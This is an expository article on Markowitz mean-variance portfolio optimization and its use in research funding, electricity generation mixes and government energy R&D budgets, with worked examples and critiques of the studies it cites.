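# Mean-variance portfolio optimization in public and corporate research planning

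## Mean-variance optimization and how it is carried over to research projects

Mean-variance optimization is a method for dividing money among investments whose returns are uncertain. The investor estimates each investment's average return, how much its return may vary around that average, and how closely the returns of different investments move together. The method then calculates the division with the highest average return for a chosen level of risk. Harry Markowitz published it in 1952 for buyers of securities and shared the 1990 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for this work. Companies and governments have since borrowed the method to decide which research to fund, though sometimes they have adopted little more than the term "portfolio".

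The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published some similar ideas in 1940, and John Burr Williams had argued in 1938 that a company is worth the present value of its future dividends. According to Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, Markowitz thought of his theory in a library while reading Williams. Future dividends are uncertain, so an investor who follows Williams has to work with their expected value, and one who cares only about expected value should put all the money into the stock where it is highest. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected this rule because it never ranks a diversified holding above the best single one, although people do diversify and are sensible to do so. Williams had suggested spreading the money over the securities with the highest expected return and relying on the law of large numbers to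 remove the risk, but Markowitz objected that returns on securities are too closely correlated for that.

### Return, variance and the efficient frontier

The return on an investment is what it yields per unit of money invested. Since nobody knows the return in advance, the theory represents it as a list of possible results, each with a probability. Suppose an investment yields 2, 6 or 10 percent, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. Its expected return, the probability-weighted average, is 6 percent. Its variance is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances from the expected return. The results 2 and 10 are each 4 away from 6 and have a combined probability of one half, so the variance is ½ × 4² = 8. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 2.8 percent, and has the same unit as the return.

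The covariance of two investments is the probability-weighted average, over all possible outcomes, of the product of their returns' deviations from their own averages. It is positive if the two tend to do well and badly together. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between -1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two returns always rise and fall together, while 0 means they have no such tendency.

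A portfolio is a set of holdings with a share of the budget for each. Write wᵢ for the share in holding i, μᵢ for its expected return and σᵢⱼ for the covariance between holdings i and j (σᵢᵢ is simply the variance of i). Then

expected return of the portfolio = Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ

variance of the portfolio = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ

A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its holdings' expected returns. Its variance includes a term for how the returns of each pair of holdings vary together, so an investment that looks poor by itself can still improve the portfolio if its returns move differently from the rest.

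Some portfolios are plainly wasteful, because another one offers a higher expected return at the same or lower variance. Those that remain after an investor has struck out the wasteful ones form the efficient frontier. Markowitz left the choice among them to the investor's taste. The usual modern statement of the problem builds the taste in:

maximize Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ − (λ/2) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

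The number λ (lambda) is the investor's risk aversion, which sets how much expected return he or she will give up to reduce variance. The factor of one half only simplifies the algebra. Markowitz also required that no share be negative, which rules out selling borrowed securities. The same constraint applies to a research funder, who cannot spend a negative amount on a project. Boyd and colleagues also give an equivalent version that maximizes expected return under a ceiling on variance, and they consider the ceiling easier to interpret than a risk-aversion number.

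### An example with two assets

Asset A has an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20. Asset B has an expected return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. With a share w in A, a correlation ρ and the rest of the money in B,

expected return = 8w + 5(1 − w)

variance = 400w² + 100(1 − w)² + 400ρw(1 − w)

| Share in A | Expected return | Standard deviation, correlation 0 | Standard deviation, correlation 0.8 |
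|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At correlation 0, the least risky mix is 20 percent A. It has a higher expected return and lower risk than B alone, even though A is twice as risky as B. Nobody who accepts the inputs has a reason to hold B alone, and the efficient frontier runs from the 20 percent mix to A alone.

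At correlation 0.8, adding any A raises the risk, so the least risky choice is to hold only B. When an investor who holds only B moves a very small share into A, the variance changes at the rate 2(ρ × 20 × 10 − 10²) per unit of share. This rate is negative only if the correlation ρ is below 10/20, the standard deviation of the safer asset divided by that of the riskier one. Above 0.5, adding A can still be worthwhile for its higher return, but it no longer lowers the risk below that of B.

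The investor's risk aversion, λ, then determines the point on the frontier. At correlation 0, an investor with λ = 0.02 should split the money evenly, and one with λ = 0.05 should put 32 percent into A. At correlation 0.8, the investor with λ = 0.05 should put nothing into A. These values of λ are small because the returns are in percent. If returns are written as fractions (0.08 instead of 8), they become 2 and 5.

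Correlation limits how much diversification can reduce risk, however many assets a portfolio holds. If an investor splits money evenly among n investments, each with standard deviation σ and every pair with correlation ρ, the variance of the portfolio is σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]. With ρ = 0, ten holdings cut the standard deviation by 68 percent. With ρ = 0.3, they cut it by 39 percent, and no number of holdings can cut it by more than about 45 percent. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this the "law of the average covariance". He had made the same point in 1952, noting that sixty railway securities diversify less well than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

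### Why research planners borrowed the method

A research funder faces much the same problem as Markowitz's investor. It receives more proposals than its budget can cover, cannot know which will work, and may see several fail for the same reason. Wallace and Rafols (2015), in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy*, trace how the idea spread from firms to public agencies. Writing on how firms should manage many research projects at once, judging them by their collective value, emerged after the Second World War and grew from the 1960s on. Public agencies adopted the vocabulary later, as governments pressed them to manage like companies and account for their spending. Specialists also adapted the mathematics. Ringuest, Case and Graves (2004), in *Mean–Gini analysis in R&D portfolio selection*, turned to financial portfolio models because some earlier project-selection techniques handled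 risk badly and others did not produce efficient portfolios. Their model requires two numbers for each project, the expected return and the Gini coefficient, which is another measure of dispersion.

An example in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* (Buzzacchi, 2022) shows what a funder might gain from mean-variance optimization. Three proposals, here called P, Q and R, pursue the same goal. Their expected returns per unit of funding are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.70, and their standard deviations are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22. P and Q use very similar methods, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. R takes a different approach, and its returns are uncorrelated with Q's and have a correlation of 0.3 with P's. An agency that can fund two projects and ranks proposals by score will choose P and Q, for an expected return of 0.975 and a standard deviation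 of 0.27. Funding Q and R instead lowers the expected return to 0.825 and the standard deviation to 0.17. Buzzacchi's risk-averse agency prefers Q and R, even though P has the best score.

An agency prefers Q and R to P and Q only if it has a fairly strong dislike of risk, with λ above about 6.8 in the objective above. An agency indifferent to risk should keep funding the top-scoring projects. The example also counts against the common hope that a portfolio approach would lead agencies to back bolder research, because the project that drops out is P, which has the highest return and the highest risk.

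### The five premises of the analogy

Treating research projects like securities requires five premises. All five appear in Markowitz's paper, though some get only a line or a footnote because they are harmless for a buyer of shares.

1. The returns of projects add up.
2. Variance is what the funder wants to avoid.
3. The funder can split money in any proportion, and projects do not affect one another.
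4. Spending on an option does not change its return per unit of money.
5. The funder knows the means and covariances.

Returns on shares can be added up because they are all money, but the values of discoveries often can't be. John Nash and Ennio De Giorgi independently solved the same open problem about elliptic partial differential equations at the same time, by different methods. Buzzacchi cites them in favour of diversification, since a funder who had backed both would have run less risk of ending up with no solution. That is right, but the second proof was worth much less than the first because the problem only had to be solved once, so a formula that sums the two overstates what the funder got. Wallace and Rafols go further and doubt that a common unit exists at all. In their view, a purely monetary account of public research is impossible because the impact of the research is hugely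 uncertain, and undesirable because it bypasses the public argument over which outcomes a society wants.

Variance penalizes results far above the average as much as results equally far below it. Markowitz thought his rule a better guide to investment than to speculation, where a taste for lopsided gambles may play a part. Boyd and colleagues note that the quadratic utility function usually associated with the method, R − (λ/2)R², peaks at a return of 1/λ, so an investor with λ = 0.02 would consider any return above 50 percent worse than 50. They answer that the method is equivalent to maximizing a sensible utility function if returns are normally distributed, and that in practice it works well on securities even when they are not. The method is harder to justify for research, because the returns on a project that either succeeds or yields nothing are far from normally distributed. Buzzacchi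 relies on data that Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff gathered on patents, start-ups and new drugs, in which the top tenth of each sample always brought in more than 48 percent of the revenue and often more than 80. A funder whose revenue comes mainly from a few large successes has little reason to dislike variance as such.

It is also unclear whose risk should matter. Scientific knowledge is a public good, so if one agency pays for Q and another for R, society gets the same diversification as if a single agency had paid for both. Buzzacchi concludes that an individual agency need not hold a balanced portfolio, although it should still consider how its projects fit with what others fund. Agencies may still be cautious, because their future budgets depend on past results and their decision-makers dislike failure.

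A fund manager can put 3.7 percent of a budget into one company, but half a clinical trial may yield no answer. Buzzacchi describes scientific projects as "lumpy" because the agency must take the whole project or reject it. The method also requires that the return on a project not depend on what else the funder has chosen, although returns may be correlated. Covariances can represent two projects that tend to fail together because they share a technique or a facility, but not a project whose success makes another more valuable or one that is useless until another has finished.

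The fourth premise, which Markowitz states in his algebra, is that the return on each security is independent of the amount invested in it. He adds in a footnote that his results depend on returns being independent of the investor's own portfolio. Someone who buys a hundred shares in a railway does not change how well the railway runs, but a research agency may be paying for most of the work in a field, and its first million might hire the best team while its tenth goes to people with weaker ideas. Buzzacchi notes that good proposals are in limited supply, so an agency that diversifies by funding more proposals lowers the average quality of what it funds. Spending can also raise returns if a technology improves as people build and use it.

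Markowitz divided the choice of a portfolio into two stages, forming beliefs about the future and then choosing a portfolio based on them, and his paper covered only the second. To estimate the means and covariances, he suggested using past statistics, corrected by the judgment of "practical men". Calculation was once an obstacle as well: in 1963 a problem with 100 securities took 33 minutes on an IBM 7090 computer, and today it takes microseconds. Estimating the inputs is still difficult, and more so for research projects than for shares. Research projects have no market price, before or after they are carried out, and most have no record from which to compute a variance. Twenty proposals require 20 expected returns, 20 variances and 190 correlations, whereas a review panel typically produces one score for each proposal. An agency could assume that the projects are independent, in which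 case, as Buzzacchi observes, judging them one by one is no great mistake, but this leaves out the covariances, which were the reason for borrowing the method. Guessing the covariances is risky because small errors in the inputs can change the optimal portfolio greatly.

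## Electricity generation mixes as portfolios

Decades of price records exist for coal, oil and gas, so a planner who treats power stations as securities can calculate many of the covariances that a research funder would have to guess. D. Bar-Lev and S. Katz pioneered this approach in 1976, applying it to the fossil fuels that regulated American utilities bought. *Fuel mix diversification incentives in liberalised electricity markets* (Roques, Newbery and Nuttall, 2006) recounts that Bar-Lev and Katz compared the utilities' purchases with the efficient frontier in each region and found that the utilities had generally diversified efficiently, but with high returns and high risk. Bar-Lev and Katz blamed regulation that let utilities pass their costs on to customers, which encouraged them to take risks.

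Shimon Awerbuch, later a renewable energy adviser at the International Energy Agency (IEA), applied the method to whole generating mixes from 1995 on. Planners usually looked for the plant with the lowest cost per kilowatt-hour, which he compared to finding yesterday's best stock and holding nothing else for thirty years. He and Martin Berger analysed the European Union's mix in a 2003 IEA paper. A companion report, Berger, Awerbuch and Haas (2003), in *Versorgungssicherheit und Diversifizierung der Energieversorgung in der EU*, details the calculation.

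### Return and risk for a power plant

Berger and colleagues define the return on a technology as the electricity it yields per unit of cost. Electricity from existing gas plants cost 2.76 cents per kilowatt-hour, including construction, fuel and maintenance, so its return is 1/2.76 = 0.362 kilowatt-hours per cent. Coal has a return of 0.318, nuclear 0.253 and new wind turbines 0.271. Inverting costs makes the results look like a textbook chart of securities, but it introduces a small error. Averaging kilowatt-hours per cent is correct only if the weights are shares of money spent, and Berger and colleagues use shares of electricity generated. For the EU's mix in 2000, their method gives an average cost of 3.31 cents, while averaging the costs directly gives 3.38.

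The model estimates fuel risk from the standard deviations and correlations of annual percentage changes in fuel prices from 1989 to 2000. The correlation between gas and coal is 0.48, while uranium has slightly negative correlations with all three fossil fuels.

They had no such records for other costs, so they used figures from financial markets. An owner must pay fixed maintenance costs much as a company must pay interest, so they assigned these costs the standard deviation of American corporate bonds, 8.7 percent. For variable maintenance costs and the construction of large plants, they used the American stock market's, about 20 percent. They set the correlations by judgment, at 0.7 between the same kind of cost in two technologies and 0.1 or zero otherwise. Price histories cover about two thirds of the cost of electricity from gas, but only a quarter of the cost of nuclear power and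 none of the cost of wind.

### Why a costlier source can help

The simplest version of the model counts only fuel risk, so it treats wind as riskless. In 2000 the EU's conventional mix (40 percent nuclear, 32 coal, 20 gas and 8 oil) had an estimated average cost of 3.31 cents, and wind cost 3.97. A conventional mix of 41 percent gas, 42 percent coal and 17 percent nuclear would cost only 3.08 cents but depend more on fossil fuel prices. If planners used this mix for 70 percent of the electricity and wind for the rest, the average cost would be about the same as the original mix's and the risk would be lower, because the cost of wind doesn't change. Planners who accept the original risk can use less wind and more of the cheaper conventional mix, which lowers the average cost.

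In this example, wind's steady cost lets planners replace nuclear power, which is about as expensive as wind, with cheaper and riskier fuels. Awerbuch had found something similar for the United States. Adding 3 to 6 percent renewables at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour to the American mix of gas and coal reduced its cost, its risk or both. At 8 cents, still more than gas or coal, a 25 percent share of renewables left the average cost unchanged and cut the risk considerably. Awerbuch (2006), in *Portfolio-Based Electricity Generation Planning*, concludes that planners should compare whole mixes, since a technology's own cost doesn't show what it contributes to the mix.

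The full European model adds maintenance and construction risk and separates old plants from new ones. It covers five sources that together generated 86 percent of the EU's electricity in 2000.

| Mix (percent of output) | Gas | Coal | Oil | Nuclear | Wind | Return (kWh per cent) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU in 2000 | 20.1 | 31.7 | 7.7 | 39.5 | 1.0 | 0.302 | about 0.034 |
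| EU projection for 2010 | 34.0 | 23.4 | 6.1 | 33.7 | 2.8 | 0.314 | higher than in 2000 |
| Least risky at the return of 2000, no limits | 12.1 | 41.6 | 0 | 0 | 46.3 | 0.302 | about 0.027 |
| Least risky at the return of 2000, with limits | 19.9 | 36.5 | 1.4 | 34.3 | 7.9 | 0.302 | about 0.033 |

Berger and colleagues plot the risk of the actual mixes but do not give the numerical values. They say that the 2000 mix is as risky as a particular efficient mix, which has a calculated return of 0.310. Interpolating between their printed frontier values gives a standard deviation of about 0.034 at that return. The last two figures in the column are interpolated in the same way.

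The projected mix for 2010 is cheaper and riskier than that of 2000, so whether it is an improvement depends on the planner's risk aversion. The mix without limits reduces risk by about a fifth at no extra cost, but nobody could have built it by 2010 because it needs 46 percent wind and the closure of every nuclear plant. The model omits the cost of decommissioning those plants and counts their construction cost, 2.26 of the 3.95 cents per kilowatt-hour, as a saving, although the owners have already spent that money. The last row caps wind at its estimated potential for 2010 and forbids the expansion of old plants, which limits the reduction in risk to a few percent.

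Awerbuch and Yang (2007), in *Efficient electricity generating portfolios for Europe*, applied the same analysis to the mix projected for 2020. They found mixes with more wind and nuclear power that had lower costs, risk and carbon dioxide emissions, and estimated that the benefits justified investing 250 to 500 billion euros. A shortage of wind, especially offshore, limited the gains.

### Whose risk the portfolio minimizes

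Awerbuch and his co-authors count only costs, because they take society's point of view. A company that sells electricity in a competitive market cares about profit, which also depends on the price of electricity. Roques and colleagues therefore took the position of a British investor choosing between gas, coal and nuclear plants. They measured the return on a plant by its net present value, which is its future revenues minus its costs, discounted at 10 percent a year. They calculated this value for each plant under 100,000 random combinations of electricity, fuel and carbon prices. Most of the correlations came from British prices between 2001 and 2005. The table gives expected net present values in millions of pounds per gigawatt, with standard deviations in brackets.

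| Plant | Prices independent | Prices correlated as observed | Electricity price fixed by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 111 (586) | 139 (233) | 134 (331) |
| Coal | −76 (426) | −73 (336) | −68 (116) |
| Nuclear | −42 (378) | −43 (377) | −41 (39) |

Electricity prices had a correlation of 0.89 with gas prices and 0.56 with coal prices. The most expensive plant running sets the market price, and that was often a gas plant. When gas prices rose, electricity prices did too, so a gas plant's revenue rose along with its costs. A nuclear plant's costs hardly change, so its profits rise and fall with the price of electricity.

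With the observed correlations, gas has both the highest expected value and the lowest risk. Diversification reduces risk only slightly because the returns of the plants have a correlation of about 0.6. Moving 10 percent of an all-gas portfolio's capacity to coal lowers the standard deviation from 233 to 231 and the expected value from 139 to 118. Adding nuclear plants reduces risk even less. The efficient mixes consist almost entirely of gas, which is consistent with the previous decade in Britain, when most new plants burned gas.

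A long-term contract that fixes the price of electricity reverses the ranking of risks. Gas becomes the riskiest plant and nuclear by far the safest, and their returns are almost uncorrelated. A portfolio of half gas and half nuclear has a standard deviation of 167, compared with 331 for gas alone. Roques and colleagues conclude that investors with such contracts would hold both. At a discount rate of 10 percent, this is true only for investors who must build a set amount of capacity. Nuclear plants lose money on average at that rate, so anyone free to build less would do better with fewer gas plants and no nuclear ones. The conclusion is stronger at 8 percent, where all three plants are profitable on average and investors with contracts choose mostly nuclear.

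A mix that is safe for investors can be risky for their customers, who pay more for electricity whenever gas prices rise. Customers could in theory protect themselves by buying shares in a nuclear company. In 2005, for example, the share price of British Energy, which ran nuclear plants, had a correlation of 0.91 with the price of electricity for delivery the following year. Few households do this, and Roques and colleagues doubt that the market rewards diversity enough. They suggest long-term contracts, taxes that differ by technology, or an obligation on suppliers to buy from several kinds of plant. Bar-Lev and Katz had found a related problem under regulation, where utilities chose the fuels and customers bore the risk.

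Investors also change the correlations through the plants they build. Each new gas plant makes it more likely that gas sets the price of electricity, which strengthens the correlation between gas and electricity prices that protects the owners of gas plants. Markowitz's method assumes that an investor's purchases don't affect the covariances.

### What price histories leave out

Wind looks safe in the European model partly because Berger and colleagues set its construction risk to zero, since turbines are small and quick to build, and leave out the cost of backup for calm days. The only remaining risk is in maintenance costs, which they treat like corporate bonds, so wind's standard deviation is about 0.02. They justify omitting backup with studies in which a wind share of 5 to 10 percent required little or no change in grid operation. This is reasonable for the mix with 7.9 percent wind,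 but not for the one with 46 percent. If gas plants supply the backup, the cost of wind power also depends on gas prices, and wind's advantage shrinks.

Past correlations are also unstable. Berger and colleagues mention that American gas and coal costs had a correlation of 0.9 over 25 years but -0.4 in the 1990s, so the benefit of combining the two fuels depends on the period chosen. In Britain, the correlation between coal and electricity prices was -0.43 in 2001, 0.89 in 2003 and about zero in 2005. The correlation between gas and electricity prices, which matters most to Roques and colleagues, was steadier, at between 0.68 and 0.98. However, Roques and colleagues correlated price levels, and two prices that both rise for several years will have a high correlation even if their monthly movements have little in common.

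Andrew Stirling, a researcher on energy diversity, rejects the method altogether. He distinguishes risk, where one can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where one can't, and ignorance, where one doesn't know many of the outcomes. He thinks ignorance dominates decisions about electricity and that diversification is a response to it. A variance calculated from fuel prices leaves out war, terrorism, engineering faults and regulatory intervention, which are among the main reasons to diversify.

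Stirling would measure diversity directly, with the Shannon–Wiener index, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of source i. The index is zero for a single source and highest when all shares are equal. It is 1.30 for the EU's mix of 2000 and 0.98 for the efficient mix with 46 percent wind, so the lower-variance mix is less diverse. The index needs no probabilities, but it depends on the choice of categories and treats coal and gas as no more alike than coal and wind.

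Berger and colleagues reply that past price swings already contain many surprises, such as wars and decisions by the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, and that similar events recur even if none repeats exactly. They concede that a radical change could upset the historical pattern, and limit their study to what probabilities can describe. Their reply is fair for fuel prices in principle, but it is weakened by their data. They appeal to three decades of events but estimate risk from 1989 to 2000, which leaves out the oil shocks of the 1970s. The reply doesn't help with nuclear power, because they exclude accidents and the storage of spent fuel. Mean-variance optimization can show that a mix is needlessly exposed to fuel prices, but a mix with low variance isn't necessarily secure.

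### Choosing plants and choosing research

Several of the premises from the previous section hold reasonably well for power plants. Customers can use electricity from coal or wind equally well, so the outputs can be added together, and in a system as large as Europe's each plant is small enough that planners can choose almost any share for each technology. Research on power plants is different. Wind research may lead to cheaper turbines, and a successful design can be used for every turbine built afterwards. Fuel prices also can't be used to predict which research projects will fail together. Coal and gas plants have correlated costs, but research on a better coal boiler can fail while research on a better gas turbine succeeds. Two kinds of solar cell, neither of which uses fuel, may both fail because of the same material.

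Studies of generating mixes can still help estimate what a research success would be worth. In Awerbuch's American example, a programme that cut the cost of renewables from 12 to 8 cents would raise their useful share from a few percent to a quarter. A government dividing its research budget also needs to know how likely the programme is to succeed and how much another million would improve its chances, neither of which can be estimated from fuel prices.

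## Government research budgets in energy, space and defence

Models of a government's research budget rely on judgments about each programme's prospects. The modeller must also decide whether to subtract a penalty for variance, as Markowitz does. A government usually wants a public benefit from research, such as cheaper energy or a working spacecraft, and it isn't obvious that taxpayers are better off when the results vary less.

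### A space agency and a naval research programme

Pereira and Veloso (2009), in *R&D activity selection process*, designed a procedure for large public and non-profit research organizations. The organization first defines a programme's objectives, then divides the budget among fields of application and areas of technology, and finally selects individual activities. To divide the budget, it estimates a risk and a return for each area and project and applies Markowitz's model to them. Pereira and Veloso illustrate the procedure with a scenario for a space agency. Such an agency would have to rely largely on judgment to estimate both risk and return.

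Even with perfect estimates, the variance penalty can lower a research programme's score when its potential benefit rises. Suppose a propulsion programme has a 10 percent chance of yielding 20 units of benefit per unit of money and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected return is 2 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36. An agency with a risk aversion λ of 0.05 that subtracts λ/2 times the variance from the expected return would give it a score of 2 − 0.025 × 36 = 1.1. If a success were worth 40 units instead, the expected return would double to 4, but the variance would rise to 144 and the score would fall to 0.4, even though the chance of success was the same.

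Space research fits the model badly for other reasons too, according to Wicht, Bignon and Szajnfarber (2012), in *Exploring R&D Investment as a Space Sector Technology Management Lever*. A new technology pays off only if the mission that uses it succeeds. The mission may need several new technologies at once, politicians may delay or cancel it, and its results often have no market value. They simulated a representative space agency and found that the best allocation depended on how well managers could judge a project's chances and on how the projects depended on one another.

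Correlation between technologies can help an agency when a mission needs all of them to work. If a mission needs two technologies that each have an 80 percent chance of working, both will work 64 percent of the time if their chances are independent, but 80 percent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. This correlation would be penalized in mean-variance optimization.

*Managing the Public Sector Research & Development Portfolio Selection Process* (Schwartz, 2016), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, examines the 421 submissions to the school's Naval Research Program for the 2017 fiscal year. Schwartz removed unsuitable submissions and weighted the remaining 196 by how well they matched the organization's mission. He then gave each a value and a probability of success, combined these into a cost-adjusted benefit, and selected the set of proposals with the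 highest total benefit within the budget. A lower probability of success reduces a proposal's benefit, but the method does not consider the variance of the portfolio's results.

The selected proposals mostly had medium to very high values and probabilities of success. Schwartz's own examples of successful federal funding suggest that a government may not want such a selection. One is the algorithm behind Google's search engine, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed as students with support from part of a $4.5 million grant for digital libraries. A panel would have had difficulty estimating the value or probability of that result in advance. Adding up cost-adjusted ratios also favours cheap proposals. Two small projects with a ratio of 2 each score higher than one project with a ratio of 3 that costs as much as both, although the single project would produce more benefit for the same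 money.

### From expert judgments to an energy research budget

Chan and Anadon (2016), in *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, also maximize expected benefit, but calculate it from a model of the whole energy system. They study six areas of research at the US Department of Energy: fossil fuels, nuclear power, solar panels, energy storage, bioenergy and vehicles. The department spent $2.1 billion on these areas in 2009, over half of its budget for applied energy research.

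The calculation starts with surveys of about 100 experts between 2009 and 2011. Each expert recommended a research budget for their own area, then estimated what its technologies would cost in 2030 under four levels of funding: business as usual, and half, one and ten times the recommended budget. For each level, the expert gave a low, middle and high cost (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). Chan and Anadon used only one expert per area in the optimization, choosing someone whose estimates were close to the average.

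The research team also needed to know how the costs of the 25 technologies would move together, since research that makes grid batteries cheaper may also make car batteries cheaper. It had asked experts about such links only in the vehicle survey, because the questions tired them. The team therefore proposed the correlations itself and assumed that many pairs of technologies were independent.

Chan and Anadon converted costs into benefits using MARKAL, a model of the American energy system that calculates the cheapest way to meet a given demand for energy over several decades. They ran it 1,200 times with randomly drawn costs. Each run gave an economic surplus, which is the difference between what consumers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, plus what producers earned above their costs.

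MARKAL is too slow to run separately for every possible research budget, so they used the same 1,200 runs for all of them and changed only the weights. Write R for a division of money among the six areas, xⱼ for the costs in run j and S(xⱼ) for the resulting surplus. The expected surplus under R is approximately

E[S | R] ≈ (1/1200) Σⱼ [p(xⱼ | R) / k(xⱼ)] S(xⱼ)

Here p(xⱼ | R) is how probable the costs in run j would be under budget R, and k(xⱼ) is how probable they were in the original random draw. A run with very cheap batteries therefore gets more weight if R includes a lot of money for storage. With 25 costs, a few runs may carry most of the weight for a given budget, so individual estimates can be noisy.

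Chan and Anadon repeated this calculation for 262,144 budgets, covering every combination of eight funding levels in the six areas. They fitted a quadratic surface to the results, with terms for each area's funding, its square and its product with the funding of each other area. They then looked for the highest point on the surface within a given total budget, using an objective that did not include variance.

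### What the energy model recommends

The table compares actual spending in 2009 with the optimal division of several larger budgets, in billions of dollars a year. The figures in brackets are the extra dollars of economic surplus in 2030 from spending one more dollar a year on that area.

| Research area | Spent in 2009 | Budget of 2.5 | Budget of 5 | Budget of 10 | Budget of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
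| Energy storage | 0.08 | 0.08 (190) | 0.66 (26) | 0.57 (3.7) | 0.53 (2.0) |
| Solar panels | 0.17 | 0.10 (95) | 0.98 (26) | 1.10 (3.9) | 1.02 (2.1) |
| Bioenergy | 0.21 | 0.15 (73) | 1.19 (26) | 1.62 (3.9) | 1.56 (2.1) |
| Vehicles | 0.44 | 0.33 (31) | 0.33 (20) | 2.80 (3.9) | 2.89 (2.1) |
| Nuclear power | 0.51 | 0.60 (15) | 0.60 (9.1) | 2.65 (3.9) | 3.73 (2.1) |
| Fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.25 (8.1) | 1.25 (5.1) | 1.25 (3.5) | 5.27 (2.1) |

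Storage and solar panels have the highest returns at first, followed by bioenergy. Chan and Anadon found similar priorities when they minimized carbon dioxide emissions instead of maximizing surplus. Their representative experts had each recommended a budget for one area without comparing it with the others. These budgets added up to $5.3 billion, with only $0.1 billion for storage but $2.85 billion for fossil fuels. The optimal division of a similar total is very different, although it uses the same experts' cost estimates.

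Chan and Anadon conclude that actual spending is far from the optimum and that, compared with an optimal budget of $4 billion, the government spends too little on storage, solar panels and fossil fuels. The evidence is much better for storage and solar panels than for fossil fuels. In the optimal allocation of a $2.5 billion budget, half the money goes to fossil fuels, even though an extra dollar there earns the least. Chan and Anadon kept funding within the range that the experts had considered, and the fossil fuel expert had recommended expensive demonstration plants. The optimum for fossil fuels stays at $1.25 billion for every budget up to $10 billion, which suggests that it is set by the lower limit. Actual spending of $0.70 billion was below that limit, so the model was bound to show underspending.

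They also conclude that the returns justify a tenfold increase over the 2012 budget, but the largest budget they considered, $15 billion, is about eight times their 2012 figure of $1.8 billion. At $15 billion, an extra dollar still raises the surplus in 2030 by about $2.10. If the government spends that dollar in 2015, the return is about 5 percent a year by 2030, plus any benefit in later years. The model leaves out the economic cost of raising taxes, but it also leaves out most of the harm from pollution, which research could reduce.

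A sudden increase in a research budget might achieve less than Chan and Anadon's model predicts, because it takes time to train scientists. They mention the US National Institutes of Health, whose budget rose quickly and then fell. A slow and steady increase might have achieved more. Their model treats research spending as a single decision, so it can't represent this problem.

In the model, the experts' $5.3 billion budget raises the median surplus by $29 billion a year in 2030 and by $54 billion in 2050, compared with continued spending at the 2009 level. It also makes the surplus more variable, so a sufficiently risk-averse planner who followed Markowitz's formula would choose the smaller budget. Yet the larger budget improves bad results as well as good ones, raising the surplus by $48 billion at the 5th percentile and by $90 billion at the 95th. Most of the added variance comes from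 very good results.

The same comparison gives a better measure of risk for a government that has promised to limit emissions, which is the chance of meeting its target. If the government continues to spend as it did in 2009, annual carbon dioxide emissions have a 9 percent chance of falling below 6 billion tonnes in 2050. With the larger budget, the chance is 66 percent. A government can raise this chance while making the economic results less predictable.

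### Why the money spreads without a penalty for variance

An investor who ignores variance buys only the stock with the highest expected return, but in energy research each additional dollar in an area tends to achieve less. If Bᵢ(xᵢ) is the expected benefit of spending xᵢ on area i, the funder's problem is

maximize Σᵢ Bᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ xᵢ = X

where X is the total budget. The funder should move money from one area to another until an extra dollar earns the same in every area it funds. For example, suppose the benefits are 3√x₁ and 2√x₂. The best division gives each area a share proportional to the square of its coefficient, so the better one gets 9/13 of the money, or 69 percent, and the other gets the rest. In Chan and Anadon's results, storage falls from $190 per extra dollar to $26 as its budget grows. At a budget of $5 billion, storage, solar panels and bioenergy all earn 26.

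The benefits also depend on which other technologies succeed. Storage makes solar and wind power more useful, while efficient petrol engines and electric cars compete for the same buyers. Funding competing technologies can still be worthwhile. Suppose a better engine and a better electric car would each be worth 20 alone and 25 together, and each research programme has a 50 percent chance of success. Funding one programme has an expected benefit of 10. Doubling its budget might raise its chance to 70 percent and the expected benefit to 14. Funding both programmes gives 0.25 × 25 + 0.5 × 20 = 16.25 if their chances are independent. If they always succeed or fail together, funding both gives 12.5, and the funder does better by putting all the money into one.

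Correlations therefore matter even to a funder who is indifferent to variance, because they change the expected benefit. A tendency to fail together lowers the value of a portfolio of competing technologies, as Markowitz would expect, but raises the value of a portfolio of technologies that need each other, such as those in the space mission.

In the table, the optimal storage budget falls from $0.66 billion to $0.53 billion as the total budget triples, which suggests that competition affects the optimal mix. With diminishing returns alone, every area's budget would grow or stay the same as the total rises. On a quadratic surface, the optimal storage budget can shrink only if spending on other areas lowers the return on storage research.

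Uncertainty about a technology's cost can be an advantage, because nobody has to use the technology if the research disappoints. If electricity from existing plants costs 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, research certain to produce a new source at 50 does not reduce the cost. Research equally likely to produce one at 20 or at 80 reduces the expected cost to 35, since buyers will use the new source at 20 and stay with the old one otherwise. If the possible costs were 10 and 90, the expected cost would be 30. MARKAL includes this effect because it recalculates the cheapest mix for each set of costs.

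Baker and Solak (2011), in *Climate change and optimal energy technology R&D policy*, found that research on energy technologies can't be valued properly without accounting for later choices about emissions. Their model treats emissions cuts as a recourse decision, made after the government has learned more, so it can cut further if research has made that cheap or if climate damage is severe. For a fixed budget, the optimal portfolio was "highly diversified", and its composition hardly depended on how risky climate damages were. The risk did affect how much the government should spend on research in total, though greater risk did not always call for more spending.

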